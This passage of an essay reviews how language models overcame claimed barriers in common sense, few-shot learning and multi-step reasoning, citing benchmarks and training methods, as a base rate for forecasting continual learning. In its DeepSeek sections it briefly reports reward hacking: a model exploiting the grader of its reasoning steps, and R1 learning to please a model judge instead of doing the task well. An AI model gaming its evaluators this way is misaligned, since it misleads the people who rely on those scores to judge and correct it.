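The best recent evidence comes from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground with no steam. The team wrote the questions between May and July 2026 and published the results in November. They keep 432 questions private, and 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were written. The objection about training data is therefore much weaker here than it was against the GPT-4 retest.

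The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants. The team also applied a harder standard, which required a model to answer every variant in a family correctly four times, for sixteen correct answers in all. On that standard the top five averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

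A model that was right 97 percent of the time and made its mistakes at random would get all sixteen right only about 61 percent of the time. The leading models did much better because they tend to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. When a leading model failed a family, usually only one variant gave it trouble. That makes it hard to say that the model lacked the ability, but it also means that a user can't safely infer from three correct answers that the fourth will be correct.

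People who took the test alone, without calculators or other tools, were right 90.8 percent of the time. The top models beat that on a single try, even though the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of four people had solved it and at least one AI model had got it wrong while it was being written. Nobody asked the volunteers to answer sixteen times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent.

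Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across all 18 models, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. An AI judge classified the errors, and a second AI judge put the share at 72 percent. Such errors are failures of perception more than of common sense as Levesque meant it. Only four of the 136 families are labeled as tests of commonsense and physical reasoning. In the wider group of 18 families on reasoning and language, the best models averaged 89 percent on the sixteen-answer standard, equivalent to missing two families. Eighteen families are too few to establish how reliable the models' common sense is.

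### How much of this was scaling

Levesque proposed Winograd schemas in 2010, and models reached 90 percent on them nine years later, in 2019, with nearly all of the progress coming in the last year. Models took less than three years to solve the prompts that Marcus and Davis published in 2020. They answered most of the questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly within a few months, at least on a single try, although some of the models that failed those questions while the exam was being written were small and cheap.

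Size contributed to this, as the two Llama 2 scores suggest, but the 2019 breakthrough also needed the transformer, a new design, as well as pre-training on a lot of text and further training on pronoun problems. If scaling means only increasing size, then a new method solved Winograd schemas, but under Amodei's broader definition, scaling did.

Some of the later progress came from further training and different prompts. In "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", Alexander called the 2022 version of GPT-3 bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on people's judgements of its answers. Even the original GPT-3 could do better with a different prompt. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* describes a user who told the model that it was talking to Stephen Hawking, who answers silly questions clearly and correctly, and then asked it the questions that GPT-2 had failed.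 GPT-3 answered all of them well.

Common sense turned out not to require a hand-written store of facts. The optimists were right about this under any definition of scaling, and the researchers who expected special machinery were wrong. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. In 2022 Alexander gave a 66 percent chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for example beat a ten-year-old. The leading models of 2026 are close to that on a single try.

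Models still make some mistakes of the kind Marcus described. In 8 percent of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues examined, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle even though the question had changed a crucial detail.

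## Learning from a few examples

Critics also complained that neural networks needed too many examples. The standard collection of handwritten digits had 6,000 training images of each digit, whereas a person can usually learn an unfamiliar letter from one example. Of the barriers that AI has overcome, this one most resembles continual learning, because it also concerns how a machine learns.

### Omniglot and the missing ingredients

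Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested the complaint in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They collected 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems in a dataset called Omniglot. In one test, a person or program saw a single image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else, all from one alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95 percent of the time. People were wrong 4.5 percent of the time and a standard image network 13.5 percent. A network that other researchers had optimised for learning from one example (one-shot learning) was still wrong 8 percent of the time.

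Lake and colleagues wrote a program that did slightly better than people, with an error rate of 3.3 percent. It represented a character as a set of instructions for drawing it, made of pen strokes and the ways they join. Given one image, it searched for strokes that could have produced it, then checked how well the same strokes, slightly varied, reproduced each of the 20 candidates.

The program and the networks had all practised beforehand on 30 other alphabets. When Lake and colleagues cut that to five, which is closer to what a person has seen, their program's error rate was still about 4 percent, but the standard network's rose to between 22 and 24 percent. So "learning from one example" involves both the number of examples of the new thing and the amount of related experience before it, and people seemed to need little of either.

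*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Lake, Ullman and colleagues, listed ingredients of human intelligence that the neural networks of the day mostly lacked. People grasp early in life how objects behave and what other people want. They build new ideas out of familiar parts and form causal models of what they see. They also learn to learn, meaning that experience with earlier tasks helps them learn new ones faster.

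The paper's other test case was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind network played it for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as well as a professional who had practised for about two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and roughly matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice. The same method reached human level on 29 of 49 Atari games, so Frostbite was an unflattering choice, but the network still had far more practice at it than the people did.

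Lake and colleagues wrote that truly human-like machines would have to "reach beyond current engineering trends", but they did not rule out that neural networks could learn this way. They left open whether the necessary ingredients had to be built in or could be learned. To the objection that people bring years of experience to a new game while the network starts from nothing, they replied that this was their point. But they suspected that networks might need more structured, causal representations of the world to benefit fully from such experience.

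Omniglot remained difficult for neural networks for years. In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed newer networks trained on tens of thousands of small one-shot problems. Some had error rates of only about 4 percent, but on an easier version of the test that mixed characters from different alphabets and added training characters made by rotating the originals. On the original test, one of the best of these methods had an error rate of 13.7 percent, no better than the standard network of 2015. When it was trained on only five alphabets, its error rate was about 30 percent. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still credited the 2015 program with the record on the hardest version.

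### What GPT-3 could do with examples

OpenAI instead gave its model an enormous amount of background experience. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues, including Amodei and Sutskever, introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its design and training method were much the same as GPT-2's, but it was trained for longer and on more varied text.

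A user can give GPT-3 a task by writing some solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with as many examples as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"), with one example ("one-shot"), and with only an instruction ("zero-shot"). The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

Given a few examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved only about half of the two-digit problems and less than a tenth of the harder ones. Memorised answers can't explain much of this, since Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like failed arithmetic, such as failing to carry a one.

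They also invented puzzles with distorted words that were unlikely to be in GPT-3's training data. In one, the model had to turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably". The table gives the percentage that GPT-3 solved.

| Task | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stray characters from a word | 8 | 45 | 67 |
| Restore a word whose letters have been rotated | 4 | 22 | 38 |
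| Unscramble all but the first and last two letters | 9 | 26 | 40 |
| Reverse a word spelled backwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size in all three conditions, and fastest when the prompt included several examples. Larger models therefore contained more knowledge and also made better use of each prompt. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the ability to learn from examples in a prompt as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that this ability came merely from a larger model and more data.

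GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples was less of a surprise inside OpenAI. The house-price example that Amodei gave Patel dates from the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. "Not great, but it does it," he said of the model's linear regression. Brown and colleagues had already seen this weak ability, and they trained GPT-3 partly to find out whether it would grow with model size.

### How predicting words can produce a learner

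OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, and Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* offers an explanation of why this taught the model to learn from a few examples. The internet is full of passages that follow their own rules, such as price lists, glossaries and pages of worked sums. A model that can work out the rule from the first few lines will predict the rest better. There are too many such passages to memorise, so training favours a general procedure for picking up rules from the preceding text.

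The essay calls this procedure a kind of Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence. In symbols, the model's prediction would be

P(answer | examples) = Σ P(answer | rule) × P(rule | examples)

where the sum runs over all the rules the model has learned to consider. Suppose that in the training text, lists of number pairs in which the second number is four more than the first are three times as common as lists in which it is double. A prompt that begins "4 → 8" fits both rules, so the model should favour adding four, and if asked about 7 it should lean towards 11. Once the prompt adds "3 → 6", only doubling fits, and the answer becomes 14. The model has learned something from the second example, although none of its weights have changed. All that has changed is the temporary state the network computes from the prompt, which Gwern compares to a second, fast-changing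 set of weights.

The evidence for this account is mostly indirect. If it is right, variety in training should matter a great deal, and Gwern cites cases where it did. Game-playing networks trained on hundreds of levels did worse on other levels, but those trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. A network trained to control a robot hand in millions of randomly altered simulations could then infer the properties of whatever hand it was controlling as it operated. Matthew Botvinick's group at DeepMind saw the same thing in networks of several designs. He said learning to learn is "something that just happens" when a system with memory trains on a series of related tasks.

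These cases show that varied training can produce a learner, but not that GPT-3 performs Bayesian inference or even learns new tasks. Brown and colleagues said it was unclear whether the examples taught GPT-3 a task or helped it recognise one it already knew. It must have learned translation during training, for instance. Its scores on the distorted words are the best evidence of new learning, though part of the jump from 8 to 45 percent may have come only from one example making the question clear. The further rise to 67 percent is harder to explain that way.

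### ARC, and rules nobody has seen before

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test that is much harder to solve by recognition. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data, and that a test should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another. The solver sees a few example pairs and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

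Increasing model size alone did little to raise scores on the ARC puzzles. GPT-3 solved none of them, and four years later the much stronger GPT-4o solved about 5 percent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent at about $20 a puzzle. It scored 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power, which would cost more than $3,000 a puzzle at the same rate. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public ARC puzzles, so its training covered the format but not the rules of the hidden puzzles.

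ARC Prize, which now runs the test, responded with harder versions, including ARC-AGI-2, which still uses grids. In the 2025 competition, where programs run offline on limited hardware, the winner scored 24 percent. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent and three other teams passed 85 percent, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Another leading system uses programs to represent rules, much as Lake and colleagues' Omniglot system represented each concept as a program. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes copies of an openly available language model that write small programs to transform the grids, test them and revise the results. The Omniglot system learned its basic pen movements from people's drawings, but Lake and colleagues had decided in advance that every program would consist of strokes and the ways they join.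 The newer system uses a general-purpose model that writes ordinary code. The critics seem to have been right that programs are a good way to capture a new rule from a few examples, and a language model turned out to be able to write them.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to Frostbite. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment how each game works and what its goal is. Early scores were low, even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI traced much of the model's difficulty to memory. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the scores tripled when the software running the test let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as the conversation grew long.

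GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect. With the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the same reasoning effort, with its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored 98.6 percent. Each full run cost roughly $17,000 to $26,000. On 96 percent of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It did this by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and planning from them. Lake and colleagues thought people did something similar when they learned Frostbite in a few minutes. By December a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent with its reasoning preserved.

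The gap between 62.7 and 98.6 percent is the most informative result for continual learning. The weights were identical in both runs, so the difference came from how much of its own experience the model could still use. That supports Amodei's view that better handling of context can help a lot. It also supports Patel's complaint that notes lose some of what a model has learned, at least when the model has to write them itself.

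### The closest precedent for continual learning

GPT-3 is one of the clearest cases of scaling on record. It appeared four and a half years after the Omniglot paper and used an existing design. OpenAI had added no component for learning from examples, yet a bigger model trained on more text could do it. Anyone who says that researchers must design a mechanism for continual learning has to explain why learning from a few examples didn't require one.

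ARC is a more mixed case. o3's result came about five years after Chollet's first puzzles and needed reinforcement learning as well as size. On ARC-AGI-3, a model came close to a perfect score after only six months, with help from software that managed the model's memory. Reinforcement learning and the memory software count as scaling under Amodei's broad definition, but as modest tweaks under a narrower one.

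But learning in the context window lasts only as long as the text does. On Gwern's explanation, training rewards learning within a document because a model that picks up the rule early predicts the rest better. The next document is usually about something unrelated, so ordinary pre-training does little to reward carrying lessons across months of work. If Gwern is right, next-word prediction should produce short-term learning but not lasting learning, however large the model.

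Developers could supply the missing reward themselves. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024) treats learning from few examples and learning without forgetting as versions of one problem, and proposes addressing both by training a network on many practice episodes that each require the skill. It describes a network that used this method to learn continually without catastrophic forgetting on Split-MNIST, a small test made from handwritten digits, where hand-designed learning rules had failed. Classifying digits is much simpler than learning a job, but the result suggests that continual learning depends more on finding the right training than on inventing a new kind of machine.

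Scaling also hasn't reduced the amount of background experience that models need. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or some 210 billion words. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cites an estimate that a young American child hears about 6 million words a year. At that rate, a child would need about 35,000 years to hear as many words as GPT-3 was trained on. Newer models train on trillions of tokens, so the gap has widened. Lake and colleagues were wrong, or at least too cautious, about what a neural network could learn from experience alone, but they are still right that people need far less of it.

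In answer, Amodei told Patel that pre-training falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, and so shouldn't be compared with a childhood. A network starts from random weights, while a brain comes with a good deal of structure. Some deep learning researchers were already making this argument in 2016. The argument works well for skills that the training text covers, because the company trains the model on that text once and every later user needs only a few examples. It helps less with knowledge specific to one workplace, such as what Patel's audience likes, because public text doesn't contain it and the model has to learn it on the spot.

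## Multi-step reasoning

In 2021, two groups of researchers tested language models on mathematics problems that take several steps, and the models did badly. Both groups extrapolated from the scores of existing models to estimate how large a model would have to be to do well, and both arrived at sizes far too large for anyone to build.

### Two forecasts from 2021

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. One of the easier ones asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. (The answer is seven: six pairs of different colours, plus two yellows.) The best model got 6.9 percent of the test problems right. Given an hour to solve 20 problems by hand, a student who disliked mathematics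 got eight right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

Making the model bigger barely helped. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights scored 5.4 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9 percent, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40 percent would take another 26 tenfold increases, to about 10^35 weights, which is the number Hendrycks and colleagues published. They concluded that relying on larger models alone was impractical and that large gains would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

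That October, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 much easier problems. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. Each problem takes two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^16 weights to solve 80 percent.

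They assumed that the score rises by a fixed number of points, *s*, whenever the number of weights, *N*, grows tenfold:

score = 33 + *s* × log₁₀(*N* / 175 billion)

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports the 33 percent figure, which is the share of problems that the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, solved after training on GSM8K's practice problems. A version with 6 billion weights solved 20.6 percent. The larger model is 29 times the size, or about one and a half tenfold increases, so *s* is roughly 8.5. Gaining the remaining 47 points would take another five and a half tenfold increases, to about 6 × 10^16 weights. Cobbe and colleagues, who described their own extrapolation as naive, used more model sizes and got 10^16, which implies an *s* nearer 10. That difference of a point and a half in *s* changes the estimate sixfold.

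Both groups claimed that size alone was a hopeless way to make neural networks reason, but neither wrote that the networks could never do so. Cobbe and colleagues came closest to naming what was missing when they wrote that models that generate one token at a time "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", so a solution that goes wrong early rarely recovers.

As a remedy, they also trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. They had the first model write 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier rated highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, which gave a reason to expect that nobody would need the 10^16 weights the paper had forecast.

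### Writing out the steps

A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it has to answer a word problem immediately, it must work out every intermediate result within that calculation. If it first writes "5 + 6 = 11", it can read the 11 as input and use it in the next step.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) got models to reason in multiple steps by putting eight solved problems in the prompt with the reasoning written out. The models imitated the format without any change to their weights. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that three sizes of Google's PaLM model solved.

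| PaLM model | Answer only | Steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 62 billion weights | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| 540 billion weights | 17.9 | 56.9 |

According to the two-point line above, a score of 57 percent would have required about 10^14 weights, roughly 200 times as many as the largest PaLM model had.

In the table, going from the smallest model to the largest without written steps adds 13 points, while adding written steps to the smallest model lowers the score by about one. Doing both adds 52 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the two changes, and a researcher who tested only one of them would have missed it.

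One problem, which asks how many 6-inch pieces Tracy can cut from a 4-foot wire, shows what the extra size contributed. The 62-billion-weight model and the largest model both wrote out their steps. The smaller one multiplied 4 by 6 without converting feet to inches and answered 24. The larger one converted the wire's length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

Wei and colleagues tested whether writing out the reasoning steps caused the improvement. Google's LaMDA model solved 6.5 percent of the problems with ordinary prompting and 14.3 percent with written steps. When it wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no written reasoning, it solved 6.4 percent. When it wrote the reasoning after the answer, it solved 6.1 percent. The researchers also read 50 of its solutions that reached the right answer, and the reasoning was sound in all but one or two.

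Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried something similar. When they had the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 write a full solution before answering, its score on MATH fell from 6.9 to 5.3 percent, probably because early mistakes caused errors in the rest of the solution. They expected written steps to help once models became more reliable, and they were right. Wei and colleagues found that written steps lowered the scores of most models below 10 billion weights. For forecasts of continual learning, this is the most encouraging episode in the history of reasoning, because a method that failed on a small model worked within a year on a large one. Testing a learning method on today's models may likewise lead us to underestimate how well it will work on later ones.

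Kojima and colleagues then showed that the solved examples weren't essential. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question, and the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent.

### What happened to the forecasts

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, June 2022) introduced Minerva, a version of the PaLM models trained further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages, cleaned so that the formulas stayed intact. Minerva wrote out its steps, and for the best results it generated dozens of solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer. This voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually only a few right answers.

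| Weights | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

These are percentages on MATH. Minerva passed the 40 percent mark 15 months after the forecast that it would take 10^35 weights.

Yet the forecast was fairly accurate about the effect of size. The line through the GPT-2 scores predicts about 10 percent for a model with 540 billion weights, and PaLM, which has that many, scored 8.8 percent without the mathematical training. The comparison is rough because the two families learned from different text, but it suggests that the forecast failed because Google changed more than size. The better text mattered most, since the smallest Minerva beat a PaLM more than 60 times its size. Hendrycks and colleagues had also found that a practice set they built helped a small model about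 as much as a 130-fold increase in weights.

The paper was right that bigger models wouldn't be enough, but mostly wrong about what else was needed. It took more suitable text, a different prompt and a vote, which are hardly the "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" its conclusion called for.

On GSM8K, the largest Minerva reached 78.5 percent with voting, just short of the 80 percent mark, with less than a ten-thousandth of the predicted number of weights. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports 81.5 percent for an even smaller model, with 1.3 billion weights, helped by a verifier of the kind Cobbe and colleagues had proposed. That model depended on the much larger GPT-3.5, which wrote the problems and solutions it learned from. The solutions were short Python programs, so the model could leave the arithmetic to the computer. By September 2024 OpenAI considered both tests too easy to tell the leading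 models apart.

### Practice with an answer key

Chain-of-thought prompting is weakened by the model's imitation of how people write solutions, since people usually leave out their false starts and checks. A model that has read mostly finished solutions has seen relatively little of how people find them.

OpenAI improved multi-step reasoning in o1 by using reinforcement learning to train the model's chain of thought, according to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the MATH benchmark, o1 scored 94.8 percent, compared with 60.3 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored 74.4 percent and GPT-4o 9.3 percent. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering.

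OpenAI gave few details of the method. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that o1 learned to search for solutions within its written reasoning, without a separate search program. The post says this "removes one of the last hard barriers to AGI". Nine months after o1's release, Patel published his essay about another barrier, continual learning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek explained a similar method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a pre-trained model with 671 billion weights and repeated the following procedure:

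1. The training program gives the model a problem and tells it to write its reasoning and then its answer.
2. The model makes 16 separate attempts.
3. A simple rule scores each final answer. Nobody grades the reasoning.
4. The program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the others.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, within a limit that keeps any one adjustment small.

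The comparison in the fourth step uses a short formula, where *r* is an attempt's reward:

advantage = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. (This example ignores the reward DeepSeek also gave for using the right format.) If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model has no difference to learn from. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

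DeepSeek first ran this procedure without showing the model any human demonstrations of reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 rounds, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches when one failed. In one solution it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back over its algebra. Cobbe and colleagues had said that models of this type had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, but R1-Zero, which used the same type of network, acquired one through training that rewarded only correct answers.

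The model could have picked up these habits from other AI systems. DeepSeek acknowledged that its pre-training text included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, as well as a lot of mathematics and code. To test this, it applied the same training to a mathematical model with 7 billion weights that another developer had released before o1 existed, and which therefore couldn't have copied o1. That model reached 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the version its developer had trained in the ordinary way. The gain was smaller than the one DeepSeek's own model made.

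### Who gets the credit

The new training stage was the main immediate cause of R1-Zero's gain on AIME, since its score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent while the network stayed the same size. Older techniques could not have replaced that stage. Majority voting over 64 answers per question raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent.

Size still mattered. DeepSeek had tried the same training on models with 7 and 16 billion weights and got no meaningful improvement. Those models started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. The training began to work at 32 billion weights and above. A small model with the right background can also benefit, as the math model in the later test did, so this wasn't a strict threshold.

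Small models could also learn what a large one had discovered. DeepSeek trained several on 800,000 examples that it had produced with R1, the finished version of the model. One with only 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9 percent on 500 problems from MATH, ahead of GPT-4o at 74.6 percent. A model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on the AIME after training on R1's examples, but 47 percent after training on its own attempts instead. A large model seems to matter much more for finding a good way to reason than for using it.

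If scaling means only increasing size, it did not remove this barrier. Greater size made the other changes work, but size alone left PaLM at 8.8 percent on MATH. On Amodei's broad definition, scaling removed the barrier completely. He told Patel that in 2017 people had worked on reasoning "as a separate thing from language models". That separate approach turned out to be unnecessary. Reinforcement learning also counts as a modest tweak, though the change in design was more modest than the work involved.

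Patel writes in his June 2025 essay that the procedure in the R1 paper looks simple, yet it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1. (They were released in March 2023 and September 2024, a year and a half apart.) He argues that if training a model on problems with checkable answers took this long, people probably underestimate how long harder advances will take.

DeepSeek's list of failed approaches supports him. The company tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the system judging it. It also tried the kind of tree search that DeepMind's AlphaGo used, but a text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game. Either idea might have seemed more promising in advance than the one that worked.

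The idea was also older than GPT-4. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers, but they used the labels to train a verifier instead of the model that wrote the solutions. STaR, a method published in 2022, retrained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning had led to a correct answer. After the central idea was published, it took about two years before it worked on hard problems. A continual learning proposal that looks promising in 2026 could take as long.

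### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple questioned how much the new models had gained. They used four kinds of puzzle that get harder as pieces are added. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They compared pairs of closely related models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, where only one had learned to reason at length.

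On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Reasoning at length delayed the collapse, and Shojaee and colleagues took this to mean that both kinds of model eventually hit the same fundamental limits.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the tests failed to distinguish reasoning from "typing". Some answers were too long for the models to write out, and some of the puzzles had no solution, so it was unfair to mark a model as failing them. The reply also argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty.

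The Tower of Hanoi shows why the length of a solution matters. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake would complete ten disks about 36 percent of the time and twelve disks less than 2 percent of the time, even though it understands the puzzle equally well in both cases.

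Apple's result still matters, because a system that can't carry out a simple rule several thousand times has a weakness, and many jobs involve long sequences of steps in which one mistake ruins the work. But a collapse on long puzzles is weak evidence that the reasoning on shorter ones was an illusion.

### From exam questions to open problems

By 2026 AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

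By July, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a system of polynomial formulas can be run in reverse. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that people can verify the counterexample extremely quickly but would be highly unlikely to find it by brute force.

In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying two large grids of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the number of arithmetic operations grows as *n*^2.25. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. The proof also establishes that no method can do better than 2.25. A computer can't show this by trying out methods,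 because the proof has to rule out every possible method.

These results refute the claim that language models can't reason through many steps. They came about five years after the best model scored 6.9 percent on MATH. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from model size and how much from reinforcement learning, because outsiders can't compare OpenAI's unreleased model with a smaller one or with one that had less reinforcement learning. The results also don't show whether a model can form new concepts while its weights stay fixed.

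The models still fail at most open problems. In October OpenAI posted solutions or partial progress on 372 problems, and *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. That is a rate of about 9 percent, which is extraordinary for unsolved research problems.

A more important limit is that rules can't grade some tasks. DeepSeek found it hard to build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing. When it used another model as the judge, longer training taught R1 to get high scores from the judge instead of doing the task well, so DeepSeek kept that part of the training short. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that his one fundamental uncertainty was about hard-to-verify tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was still almost certain that models would learn to do them, because he already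 saw skills carrying over from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't.

This method is harder to apply to learning a particular job than it was to mathematics. R1-Zero made more than five million attempts at problems with known answers, but an editor learning what Patel likes has no known answers to check against.

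## How much the record supports as a base rate

Common sense, learning from a few examples and multi-step reasoning all looked like barriers to neural networks, and models now do well on the tests that critics used. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel himself lists general understanding, few-shot learning and reasoning among the bottlenecks that AI has overcome. To make a forecast about continual learning from this record, one also has to know how many barriers remain and how long the others took to fall.

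| Claim | Stated | Fell | Delay | What removed it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas require common sense, which programs lack | 2011 | November 2019, at 90 percent | 9 years | The transformer, pre-training, extra training on pronouns | Errors on close variants of easy questions |
| Neural networks can't learn from a few examples as people do | December 2015 | May 2020, with GPT-3 | 4½ years | A larger model and more varied text | A need for far more background experience |
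| Larger models alone won't solve competition mathematics | March 2021 | September 2024, with o1 at 94.8 percent | 3½ years | Better text, written steps, reinforcement learning | Work that has no checkable answer |

"Fell" here means that models gained the ability, which doesn't always make the critics wrong. The claim about mathematics was correct, since larger models alone didn't solve it.

Other dates would be just as easy to defend. The common-sense barrier lasted only two and a half years if we count from the prompts that Marcus and Davis published in 2020 to GPT-4. The reasoning barrier lasted 15 months if a score of 40 percent on MATH is enough to overcome it. The interval in the middle row could be much longer, because GPT-3 was never tested on Omniglot, and a model first came close to a perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, nearly eleven years after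 the Omniglot paper. Patel thinks that in-context learning had no single date of arrival, because GPT-3 showed how powerful it could be and it has been improving ever since. He expects continual learning to arrive just as gradually, which would make it hard to say when that barrier had fallen.

### Laplace's rule of succession

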